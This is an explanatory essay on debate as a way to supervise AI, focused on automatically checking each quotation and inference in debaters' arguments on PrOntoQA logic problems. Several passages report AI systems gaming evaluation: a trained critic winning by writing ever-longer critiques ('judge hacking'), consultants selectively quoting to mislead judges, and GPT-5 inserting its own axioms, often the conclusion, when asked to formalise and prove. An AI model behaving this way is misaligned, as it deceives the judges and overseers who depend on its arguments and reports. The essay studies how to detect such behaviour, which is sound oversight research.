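# Automatically checking the validity of each step in debaters' written arguments

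## Debates, judges and problems with known proofs

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, or one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training models. The debater who convinces the judge earns the reward, so if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, training should push debaters towards honesty.

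Experiments on debate usually record only whether the judge picked the correct answer. The share of debates in which the judge does so is the verdict accuracy. It doesn't measure the quality of the arguments, and a debater can win with a bad argument for the right answer. When the questions are logic problems that a program generates together with their proofs, a second program, the checker, can go through the transcript and label each quotation as genuine or invented and each inference as good or bad.

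### How a debate runs

In the original version, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues present as empirical: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Their example of counting primes shows what the claim requires of a judge. Alice states how many primes lie below an enormous number and how many lie below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again and Bob picks again, until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality. In this idealised setting the judge makes no mistake on that last step, but it is an open question whether that holds for a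 real judge.

Later experiments have changed the format. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) assigns each debater an answer and runs three rounds by default. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has one model propose a solution and lets a critic agree or disagree with it, so neither model has to defend a position it would not have chosen.

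Testing whether the opponent adds anything requires a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose. In consultancy, a single debater argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Consultancy was meant as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which people who cannot tell true outputs from false ones reward whatever sounds true. With human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy. This is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time.

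Later results depend a good deal on who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their opinion before and after a debate on unfamiliar scientific topics. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Verdict accuracy alone cannot explain this split, because it does not distinguish a judge who followed the argument from one who guessed well.

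### Why the questions have known answers

Testing debate on questions with an answer key is odd, because anyone who has the key doesn't need a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They train a model on mathematics problems with only a weaker judge's opinion as the reward, and keep the correct answers aside to see when the judge is being fooled. If correct answers existed for the tasks debate is meant for, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, one would simply train on them.

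The usual compromise is a question that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls this design sandwiching, in which the experimenter tests whether the protocol raises a non-expert to the level of an expert, whose answers serve as the standard. Michael and colleagues created a gap in knowledge by letting only the debaters read a science-fiction story. General knowledge did not help the judge because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Elasky and colleagues instead show the judge the whole problem and rely on a difference in ability, using programming and abstract-reasoning tasks where a program can check the answer.

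An answer key of this kind catches only wrong verdicts. In the 2026 experiments on mathematics, the judge is told to decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and the key also consists of final answers. If two errors in a solution cancel out, the judge should therefore still rule the answer correct, and that verdict will match the key.

### True, valid, persuasive

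Three properties of an argument come apart here, and everyday speech runs them together.

Truth belongs to single statements. A conclusion is true if things are as it describes them, however anyone arrived at it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises can be false, as in the entry's example of a valid argument that every toaster is made of gold and everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The entry also gives an invalid argument with a true conclusion, which is that all popes reside at the Vatican and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because the same form can lead from true premises to a false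 conclusion (all basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball). Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. In a logic problem with a fixed list of premises, the second condition is easy to test, because a debater may start only from premises on the list.

Persuasiveness depends on the particular reader, and an argument can become more persuasive without becoming more true or valid. In early runs without a word limit in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the trained critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining itself fully. Carro and colleagues use the term judge hacking for the general pattern of a model learning to exploit a judge's biases. This can happen because debate rewards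 persuasiveness directly, and rewards truth and validity only as far as the judge responds to them.

Verdict accuracy measures whether the winner's answer matches the key, but not whether the winner's argument is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that scoring only answers inflates performance on reasoning tests in general, because models sometimes reach right answers through spurious inferences. They instead have models write proofs in a small formal language that a program can check. But debaters write in English to persuade a reader, so checking their arguments requires problems whose English is simple enough to translate back into logic.

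### Problems that come with their proofs

A synthetic proof task is a question that a program generates from formal facts and rules, so the answer and a proof of it are known in advance. The best-known source of such questions in debate research is the PrOntoQA dataset. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced it to test whether language models reach the right answer through correct reasoning.

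A PrOntoQA problem is a short paragraph of rules, such as "Every vumpus is a numpus" or "Every dumpus is not hot", followed by a question. One sentence in the paragraph places a named individual in a category ("Alex is a zumpus"), and the question asks whether a statement about that individual is true or false. The category names are invented so that a model cannot answer from background knowledge. The program also makes versions with real category names. In some of these the rules are true, and in others the names are scrambled, which can produce rules such as "All mammals are cats". The model that Saparov and He tested did much better on the true versions, apparently because it could use background knowledge to skip parts of the proof. On the scrambled versions it did about as well as with invented names, or slightly worse.

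To make a problem, the program builds a chain of three to ten categories, each a subtype of the next, and attaches properties to some of them. It places the individual somewhere on the chain and moves up a chosen number of steps. Each step uses one rule of inference, modus ponens. For example, ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) and cat(Fae) together imply carnivore(Fae). Simple templates then turn the formal statements into sentences. A checker relies on these templates being plain enough for a program to recover the logical statement from the sentence.

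A correct answer may be weak evidence that a model reasoned through the problem. In a first version of the problems, the property in the question appeared exactly once among the rules, either with "not" or without it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got almost every answer right, but it could have done so by finding that one rule and ignoring the rest. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor, a rule that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category.

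By current standards the problems are easy. *Prove What You Can* (2026) reports that strong prompting nearly solves the five-step version with invented names, and uses that version only to check that a new method does no harm. The released data stops at four or five steps, but *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses problems of up to 64 steps. Low difficulty is less of a problem for studying debate, because one of the two debaters has to defend the wrong answer however simple the problem is. The main question is whether a weak judge can see where that defence goes wrong.

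Kenton and colleagues (2024) include PrOntoQA among their nine tasks. One answer is the correct chain of reasoning, and the wrong answer negates its statements, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. The judge sees every premise that the debaters see, so it could in principle check the whole argument. Its failures come mostly from its own errors in logic.

A problem with a known proof can have other valid proofs, so a checker cannot simply compare a debater's argument with the stored one. Saparov and He describe each problem as having a unique proof, which is true if modus ponens is the only rule allowed. But people and models also merge general rules. For example, they infer from "every cat is a carnivore" and "no carnivore is herbivorous" that no cat is herbivorous. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) calculate in *Certify What You Plant* that if a reasoner may merge neighbouring rules,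 the conclusion of a chain of five modus ponens steps has 42 minimal proofs, and no single step occurs in all of them. A debater who uses one of the other 41 proofs has made no mistake. A checker therefore needs the premises and an explicit set of permitted inferences, and it has to test each step against those. The stored proof is useful mainly for telling whether a step leads towards the answer.

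### The case of Fae the cat

A small problem, adapted from the first example in Saparov and He's paper, is enough to show truth and validity separating inside a debate. It keeps real category names for readability. The premises are these:

- Fae is a cat.
- Every cat is a carnivore.
- Every carnivore is a mammal.
- No carnivore is herbivorous.
- Every rodent is a mammal.
- Every rodent is herbivorous.

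The question is whether Fae is herbivorous, and the proof that Fae is not takes two steps. Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. The rules about rodents are the distractor. In PrOntoQA, the distractor category has no connection to the main chain, but here rodents are also mammals, which gives the debater defending the wrong answer some material for an argument.

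Debater A defends the correct answer: "Fae is a mammal, and no mammal is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous."

Debater B defends the other: "Fae is a mammal. Every rodent is a mammal, so Fae is a rodent. Every rodent is herbivorous, so Fae is herbivorous."

B infers that Fae is a rodent because all rodents are mammals and Fae is a mammal, which is the same mistake as in the pope argument. The premises rule this conclusion out, since a rodent would be herbivorous and Fae is not. B does rather well otherwise. Both of the rules B quotes are on the list word for word, and the final inference would be fine if Fae were a rodent.

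A makes a different kind of mistake by relying on the claim that "no mammal is herbivorous", which is not among the premises and does not follow from them. The claim differs by one word from a rule in the premises, and it would be false if even one rodent existed. "Fae is a mammal" is true, though A gives no reason for it. The final inference is also valid, since if no mammal were herbivorous, Fae could not be.

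A judge who picks A gives the correct verdict, so an experiment that measures verdict accuracy counts this as a success. But the same verdict could come from a judge who worked out the two-step proof privately and ignored both speeches, or from one who accepted the invented rule because it sounded like something in the problem. The second judge would presumably also accept an invented rule from a debater on the wrong side. A partial check of the speeches would not solve this problem, because a judge who only compared quotations with the list would prefer B.

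Some debate experiments already automate part of this checking. When the judge cannot see the source article, Kenton and colleagues' software searches the article for each passage a debater quotes and marks the passage as verified or unverified. A verified mark shows only that the words are in the article, so the judge must still decide whether they support the debater's claim.

A checker for problems like Fae's has to go further. First, it translates each sentence of the speech into a logical statement and identifies which statements the debater quotes from the problem, which are new claims, and which support which. Second, it checks each quotation against the list of premises and each step (a claim together with whatever the debater offers for it) against the permitted inferences. Third, it scores the argument as a whole and compares the result with the judge's verdict. For A's speech,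 this means deciding how much credit to give a correct answer that depends on a rule nobody supplied.

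## Turning debate text into statements a program can read

Translating a speech into formulas is easy when the debater uses PrOntoQA's own sentences, because the grammar that generated them can also parse them. It is harder when debaters use their own words, because they pack several claims into one sentence, paraphrase the premises, repeat what their opponent said and appeal to the judge. Translation errors also affect every later stage. Even a checker with correct logic will accept an invalid step if the translation makes it valid.

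### Cutting up the speech and sorting the pieces

The program first has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and researchers have no standard way of doing this. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping models' reasoning early to save computation, finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. It lists methods that split the text by token or sentence, by paragraph, or at special markers the model is asked to write, and others that have a model split the text afterwards. According to the paper, sentences are too small a unit for complex mathematics, where one step can take several.

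In debates on PrOntoQA problems, sentences are more often too large, meaning that they contain several statements. Saparov and He translate each template sentence into one formula because it holds only one statement. But Debater A's whole speech about Fae is a single sentence with three statements. A debate checker therefore has to split text at words like "and", "so" and "because" as well as at full stops.

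If a model splits a speech into steps, a program can easily check that the wording hasn't changed. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer explanations, tells the model to return every step as an exact piece of the original and to keep any numbering the writer used. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has a model insert split markers and change nothing else, so deleting the markers should restore the original text. Running this check on every speech would catch lost or altered words, but not splits in the wrong place.

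The pieces then fall into four kinds:

- Quotations repeat a fact or rule from the problem ("Every rodent is a mammal").
- Claims are the debater's own statements, usually with something offered in support ("so Fae is a rodent").
- Remarks about the opponent report or attack the other speech ("My opponent says Fae is a rodent").
- Rhetoric has no logical content ("The judge should find this easy").

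Remarks about the opponent cause the most trouble. If the program drops "My opponent says" from the example above, it attributes B's mistake to A. It can't discard these remarks either, because a good rebuttal is also an argument. The obvious reply to B is that every rodent is a mammal but not every mammal is a rodent. The second half of that reply follows from the premises, since Fae is a mammal and not a rodent. But PrOntoQA's templates only cover statements about every member of a category or about a named individual, so a grammar for debates needs a few additional forms, such as "not every".

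The program must also check the assumptions a debater starts from. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating them into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The system divides a proof into its smallest self-contained statements and sorts them into declarations, such as introducing an assumption, and assertions, which need proof. Declarations always pass because students may assume whatever they like. In a debate about a fixed list of premises, this rule would let A present "no mammal is herbivorous" as an assumption and have it accepted without proof.

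### Matching quotations to the source

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments use software that marks quotations as verified or unverified, following a tool used earlier in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debates in that paper were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters put their quotations between special tags. The tool converts the quotation and the story to lower case, strips the punctuation and searches the story for the quotation as an unbroken string. It does not check text in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge is told not to trust such text.

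Khan and colleagues point out that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of finding out. They also compared debates with only arguments, only quotations, and both. Judges were least accurate with only arguments and most accurate with only quotations, so the prose around the quotations seems to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Model judges, however, sometimes accepted quotations labelled unverified, despite their instructions.

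Kenton and colleagues renamed the tag from "quote" to "passage". With "quote", the models often picked out lines of dialogue and extracted nothing from articles that had no characters to quote.

String matching can reject accurate quotations and accept misleading ones. In one of their debates, about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, the debater arguing that they are the same quoted the article with an ellipsis in place of a few words. The tool labelled the quotation unverified, although the omission did not change the relevant meaning. Conversely, a string search would verify "he was the thief" even if the story's full sentence were "Nobody believed he was the thief."

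The same debate shows that people can use a genuine quotation to argue for opposite conclusions. The article explains that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater concluded that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and therefore the same thing. The opponent quoted the same sentence to show that the two are separate, so even a perfect quotation tool would treat the two sides alike.

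*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example from a debate about why a family in a story is travelling. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character looking forward to having "all the babies we want". The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes a grandfather complaining that a certain vehicle model was never any good. Both quotations come from the story, but neither gives much support to the claim it is meant to back up. After training to win debates, the models quoted 96% more words, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The extra quotations may well have helped, but we can't tell from the word count whether they supported the debaters' claims.

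Quotations can also mislead by omission. When Khan and colleagues examined wrong verdicts in consultancy, they found that some consultants chose passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. In 74% of those verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

Some of these difficulties don't arise in a PrOntoQA problem. The judge sees all the premises, so a debater can't hide one. The checker can also compare formulas instead of strings. "Cats are carnivores" and "Every cat is a carnivore" have the same formula, so a paraphrase counts as a genuine quotation. A fragment of a longer sentence counts only if its own formula matches that of a premise. But a genuine quotation still may not support the debater's claim. For example, B quotes "Every rodent is a mammal" correctly but then uses it as if it meant that every mammal is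 a rodent.

### Running the grammar in reverse

Saparov and He's parser gets from a sentence back to a formula by recursive descent, in which every grammar rule has its own procedure and each procedure calls others to handle its parts. A simplified version would process "Every cat is a carnivore" like this:

1. The sentence procedure finds "Every", so it takes the branch for rules about categories. A name such as "Fae" would have led to the branch for individuals.
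2. It calls the noun procedure, which consumes "cat" and returns cat(x).
3. It checks that the next word is "is" and calls the predicate procedure, which consumes "a carnivore" and returns carnivore(x). A "not" at this point would add a negation.
4. No words remain, so the sentence procedure returns ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)).

If the next word fits none of the options, the parse fails and the sentence has no formula.

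The grammar gives each sentence it covers exactly one reading, but English sentences can have several. PrOntoQA writes "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" where the Fae problem above has "No carnivore is herbivorous". In everyday speech, the PrOntoQA version could mean either that no carnivores are herbivorous or that some are and others are not. The grammar allows only the first reading, so the parser is reliable about what the problem means, but a judge may have understood the sentence differently. The "No" version would need a separate grammar rule.

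Saparov and He count a step as incorrect if their parser can't read it. That was reasonable for their experiments, because each prompt contained eight worked examples in the template language, and the models' sentences presumably stayed close to it. Under the same rule, a debater who wrote livelier prose would appear to reason worse. For example, "Fae eats meat, and meat-eaters leave the grass alone" is a decent summary of the correct proof, but the parser would reject all of it.

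The public code, *PrOntoQA-OOD*, covers the original dataset and a later extension. Its analysis script reads a file of saved model outputs, each stored as one string that includes the predicted answer. An experimenter could run it on one speech at a time if the speeches used only the template language, but would still have to separate the two debaters' speeches and remove their remarks about each other.

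### Linking each claim to its support

The PrOntoQA parser doesn't record which statements a claim rests on. Saparov and He's test doesn't require this information, because it looks for a proof from all the premises and earlier conclusions together. To check whether a debater's own reasons support a claim, the checker needs a link from the claim to those reasons.

A model can supply the links between steps, but in a debate it may credit the speaker with reasons the speaker never gave. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing errors in models' reasoning, has GPT-5 look for the smallest set of premises that would make each step fully verifiable, drawn from the earlier steps and the original question. A's conclusion that Fae is not herbivorous does follow from the problem, so a model could link it directly to the problem and skip A's actual argument.

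When the earlier statements neither imply a step nor contradict it, *VeriCoT* (2025) uses a model to propose extra premises from the context or common sense, and keeps those that are consistent with what it has already established. This is a sensible way to expose hidden assumptions, but in a debate the added premises would be the checker's, not the debater's. The consistency test is also weak protection against invented rules. For example, "No mammal is herbivorous" is consistent with the Fae premises because they include no claim that any rodent exists.

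Simple speeches need only a mechanical rule. "So" links a claim to the statement just before it. If that statement is a general rule, the claim also links to the speaker's most recent statement about the individual. Numbering Fae's premises 1 to 6 in the order in which they appear above, and adding the grammar rule for "No", gives this result for the two speeches:

| Line | Words | Formula | Kind | Support offered |
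|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fae is a mammal | mammal(fae) | Claim | None |
| A2 | no mammal is herbivorous | ∀x (mammal(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) | Claim, matches no premise | None |
| A3 | so Fae is not herbivorous | ¬herbivorous(fae) | Claim | A1, A2 |
| B1 | Fae is a mammal | mammal(fae) | Claim | None |
| B2 | Every rodent is a mammal | ∀x (rodent(x) → mammal(x)) | Quotation | Premise 5 |
| B3 | so Fae is a rodent | rodent(fae) | Claim | B1, B2 |
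| B4 | Every rodent is herbivorous | ∀x (rodent(x) → herbivorous(x)) | Quotation | Premise 6 |
| B5 | so Fae is herbivorous | herbivorous(fae) | Claim | B3, B4 |

Lines A2 and B5 show how easily this could go wrong. A parser that accepted near matches would label A2 an exact quotation of premise 4 and hide A's mistake. B5 depends on B3, which is in the previous sentence. If the linker searched only B5's own sentence, it would link B5 to B4 alone, and the one valid inference in B's speech would appear invalid.

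### Three ways to handle free prose

The Fae speeches are unusually tidy. When debaters write more naturally, an experimenter can restrict the format, rewrite the speech or mark it up.

In a **fixed format**, the speaker states which facts or earlier steps each step relies on, so nobody has to guess how the steps connect. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) asks models for six to ten numbered steps, each citing the exact facts or earlier steps it uses. The response must end with a line stating the conclusion, and the system rejects and retries any response without one. *LogicTrack* (2026) divides each step into the premises and earlier conclusions it uses, an explanation that supplies unstated background knowledge, and a new conclusion. A second model then translates these parts for a logic solver.

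A numbered proof is less persuasive than a speech, and a judge may react to it quite differently than to fluent prose. If the aim is to test whether judges fall for persuasive but invalid arguments, this format removes much of what the experiment was meant to study. Having debaters retry when they break the format could also distort the results, if those with the wrong answer break it more often. Debaters could write both a speech and a separate proof, which would keep the prose, but someone would then have to check that the two make the same argument.

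A model can rewrite the free speech as template sentences, which the parser then converts. This makes almost everything readable to the parser. The typical error is silent repair, where the rewriter fixes a bad step. Changing A's "no mammal" to "no carnivore" and "Fae is a mammal" to "Fae is a carnivore" is enough to make A's speech a correct proof. With B, the rewriter could turn "Every rodent is a mammal" into "Every mammal is a rodent". B's faulty inference would then be valid, and the checker would report an invented premise instead of a faulty inference. Guo and colleagues treat silent repair as a central design problem, because a student whose proof the system quietly fixes can't tell whether the original reasoning worked.

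Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this kind of unfaithfulness on 303 logic problems in English. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate the premises into Lean and prove the answer. When one model did both in a single pass, 87–99% of the outputs compiled, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. But when the translation was supposed to stay fixed while the model looked for a proof, GPT-5 added axioms of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, and its errors were in the translation.

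Translation errors can be very hard to spot. In one single-pass run, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the model checking for unfaithful translations missed it. GPT-5's additions tended to follow failed proof attempts. A rewriter for debates should therefore probably never be told whether a step passed the logic test, because it could then try to fix a step that failed.

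**Marking up the original** means that a model tags the quotations, claims and links in the speech without changing the words. A program confirms this by deleting the tags and comparing the result with the original. The typical error is a missed claim. For example, "And what sort of mammal grazes all day?" looks like rhetoric but may express A2. Tagged claims in free wording also still need translating, which gets much harder outside a small fixed vocabulary. Even so, markup looks like the best default for studying debates because its mistakes are easier to find. A missed claim stays in the transcript as untagged text, while a silent repair produces a clean proof with no sign that anything was changed.

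### Measuring the parser's errors

Coverage is the share of claims for which the parser produces a formula. A person has to count the claims by reading the speeches, because claims that the parser missed don't appear in its output. Without that count, a parser's coverage could rise just because it labeled difficult sentences as rhetoric.

A translator can have high coverage and still make mistakes. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates syntactic errors, which are easy to detect because the formula breaks the rules of the formal language, from semantic errors, where the formula is well formed but has the wrong meaning. Finding semantic errors usually requires labeling by hand. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a paper on proving programs correct, reports a manual inspection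 of every translated step that distinguishes false alarms, where a good step becomes an invalid formula, from misses, where a flawed step passes the check.

Overall agreement with the hand labels can hide missed errors. Suppose 90% of steps are valid and a rewriter repairs all the others, so every step is labelled valid. These labels agree with the human ones 90% of the time but miss every invalid step. An evaluation should therefore report how often invalid steps are labelled valid separately from how often valid steps are labelled invalid, and its hand-labelled sample should include many invalid steps.

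The sample also needs to be fairly large. If 95 of 100 sampled labels agree, the 95% Wilson interval (which Saparov and He use for their accuracy figures) runs from about 89% to 98%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because steps from the same debate tend to share wording and mistakes.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests translations into logic without hand labels. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Among rules from two Texas legal codes, those that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. In a debate, the test would miss a flawed step that the model silently repaired in the first translation, because the repaired step would come back in English and produce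 the same formula again. Comparing that English with the debater's original words might catch the repair.

Unreadable claims leave a further uncertainty, which simple bounds make visible. Let N be the number of claims, I the number that are readable but invalid, and U the number that are unreadable. Counting every unreadable claim as valid gives the lowest possible rate of invalid steps, and counting them all as invalid gives the highest:

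I/N ≤ invalid-step rate ≤ (I + U)/N

For example, suppose 340 of 400 claims are readable and 34 of those are invalid. Dividing 34 by 340 gives 10%, but this assumes that the unreadable claims are no more likely to be invalid than the rest. The true rate could be anywhere from 8.5%, if every unreadable claim is valid, to 23.5%, if every one is invalid. Saparov and He's convention of marking unreadable steps as incorrect gives the upper bound. The gap between the bounds is always U/N, the fraction of claims that are unreadable, so the only way to narrow it is to make more claims readable. If the ranges for winning and losing speeches overlap, the data aren't enough to tell which side made more invalid steps.

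These bounds rely on the labels for readable claims being correct, but hand labels make it possible to correct for errors there too. Suppose the checker flags a share a of the valid steps and misses a share b of the invalid ones. If p is the true invalid rate among readable claims, the observed rate is r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which gives p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b). With r at 10%, a at 2% and b at 20%, p is 10.3%. The observed and true rates are close because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But almost a fifth of the flagged steps are valid, so a parser good enough for estimating averages may still be too unreliable for judging a single speech.

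## Deciding whether each step follows

Once the parser has turned a speech into formulas, a program can test each claim in two ways. A provability check tests whether the claim follows from anything in the problem or already proved. A cited-premise check tests whether it follows from the particular statements the debater offered for it. Saparov and He built a provability check, which suited their aim of finding out whether a model had reached a proof. It is less suitable for debate because a debater can pass with a bad reason for a right answer.

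### The PrOntoQA algorithm

The procedure takes three lists of formulas: the premises, the lines of the answer being tested and the lines of the stored proof. It also keeps a set of proved claims, initially empty. It goes through the answer in order, adding to the set each line it can prove and skipping the rest. The answer counts as a correct proof if the set ends up containing the stored proof's final conclusion.

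The logic has only two rules. The axiom rule allows a reasoner to state any premise. The hop rule is modus ponens: from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), infer g(a). To test a line φ, the program goes through these cases:

1. If φ is a premise, the axiom rule proves it.
2. If φ is in the set of proved claims, it needs no further proof.
3. If φ is about an individual, as in g(c) or ¬g(c), the program looks for a general rule whose conclusion matches φ. It then takes that rule's condition, f(c), and starts again from case 1. If it can prove f(c), it has proved φ. If not, it tries the next matching rule.
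4. If φ is a general rule, ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), the program looks for a path from f to g in a graph. Each premise of the form "every f is g" is an arrow in this graph.
5. If all of this fails, φ is not provable.

In Case 3, the program searches backwards from the claim to the facts. To prove "Fae is a mammal", it finds the rule "Every carnivore is a mammal", so it must prove "Fae is a carnivore". The rule "Every cat is a carnivore" reduces this to "Fae is a cat", which is a premise. If the program had tried "Every rodent is a mammal" first, it would have had to prove "Fae is a rodent". It has no premise for concluding that anything is a rodent, so it would have dropped that rule and tried another.

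For case 4, the Fae problem has five arrows: cat to carnivore, carnivore to mammal, carnivore to not herbivorous, rodent to mammal, and rodent to herbivorous. "No cat is herbivorous" is provable because a path leads from cat through carnivore to not herbivorous, but "No mammal is herbivorous" is not provable because no arrow leaves mammal.

### What the labels mean

The search also returns the premises it used and the number of rule applications. Saparov and He use these to label whether each line is valid, whether it skips steps, and whether it helps prove the answer.

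| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid | The two rules are enough to prove it | "Fae is a carnivore", after "Fae is a cat" and "Cats are carnivores" |
| Broadly valid | The proof also has to merge general rules | "Cats are mammals", after "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals" |
| Invalid | The program finds no proof | "Every carnivore is a cat" |
| Atomic | One rule application proves it from earlier lines | "Fae is a carnivore", as in the first row |
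| Non-atomic | It takes more than one application | "Fae is a mammal", with "Fae is a carnivore" left out |
| Misleading | It starts from the stored proof and leaves it | "Fae is a mammal", when the goal is "Fae is not herbivorous" |
| Correct | Any valid step that is not misleading | "Fae is not herbivorous", after "Fae is a carnivore" |

For reimplementation, the paper's definitions and examples are a better guide than its printed pseudocode, which differs from them in two places. The pseudocode counts two rule applications for the first hop of the stored proof, although the paper labels that hop atomic. It also marks a step as misleading only if every premise used is in the stored proof, so it would not label the paper's own example of a misleading step, which uses a premise outside that proof ("Every carnivore is a mammal").

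A misleading step contributed to one of InstructGPT's failures. The question was whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The model correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus" and next needed the rule "Every dumpus is not hot". Instead it used "Dumpuses are vumpuses", which is also a premise but leads away from the answer. When it reached the top of the chain, it invented a rule, "Numpuses are jompuses", and eventually returned to its starting point, "Alex is a zumpus". It then concluded that Alex is feisty and answered "True".

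Only "Alex is a vumpus" counts as misleading here. The next line, "Alex is a numpus", is labeled "correct" because it starts from a statement that is already outside the proof. The number of misleading steps is therefore the number of times the argument leaves the proof, however many steps it takes before returning. In a debate, the label also depends on which side is speaking, because the stored proof supports the true answer and a debater defending the false one has no proof to follow.

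### The provability check on both speeches

Debater A said, "Fae is a mammal, and no mammal is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous." The first claim passes, though it is non-atomic. The second fails because the graph has no path for it. The conclusion passes because the program finds the genuine rule "No carnivore is herbivorous" and works back from it to "Fae is a cat". The program doesn't use A's invented rule, which was never added to the set of proved claims. The final conclusion is in that set, so the algorithm counts A's speech as a correct proof.

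Debater B argued that Fae is a rodent and therefore herbivorous. The step "Fae is a mammal" passes, and so do the two rules B quoted, which are premises. "Fae is a rodent" fails because no premise has "rodent" as its conclusion. B made a converse error by reading the rule that rodents are mammals backwards. "Fae is herbivorous" also fails, because the only rule that could prove it requires Fae to be a rodent.

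That makes one invalid line for A and two for B, but the difference has little to do with how well they argued. Every question in PrOntoQA has a provable answer, so a debater's last line will always pass the provability check if their answer is true and always fail if it is false, whatever they said before it.

### Checking the reasons the debater gave

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, check each step separately to produce training data for models that grade reasoning. In their example, with the letters changed, the premises are p, p → q and q → r. A model correctly infers q from p and p → q, then infers r from q and p → q. The conclusion r does follow from the premises, but the model has cited p → q instead of q → r.

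Kamoi and colleagues add the negation of a step's conclusion to the statements the step uses, then have a solver check whether all of them can be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows. The first step is valid because p, p → q and ¬q can't all be true. In the second, q, p → q and ¬r can all be true, so the step is invalid, although a provability check would have passed both steps.

This test is only half of a cited-premise check. Kamoi and colleagues also require each step to use only the given context and earlier results. A's conclusion follows from its premises, but it fails the check because it relies on a rule that A invented.

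Neither debater gives a reason for "Fae is a mammal". A strict check would reject it, since it isn't true by logic alone. But it would be harsh to treat it like an invented rule when it can be proved from the problem, so the table below records it as unsupported but provable.

| Line | Provability check | Cited-premise check |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Fae is a mammal | Valid | Unsupported, but provable |
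| A2: no mammal is herbivorous | Invalid | Unsupported and not provable |
| A3: so Fae is not herbivorous | Valid | Follows from A1 and A2, but A2 is unproved |
| B1: Fae is a mammal | Valid | Unsupported, but provable |
| B2: Every rodent is a mammal | Premise | Premise |
| B3: so Fae is a rodent | Invalid | Does not follow from B1 and B2 |
| B4: Every rodent is herbivorous | Premise | Premise |
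| B5: so Fae is herbivorous | Invalid | Follows from B3 and B4, but B3 is unproved |

The speeches now look much more alike. Each contains one original mistake and a conclusion that follows from it.

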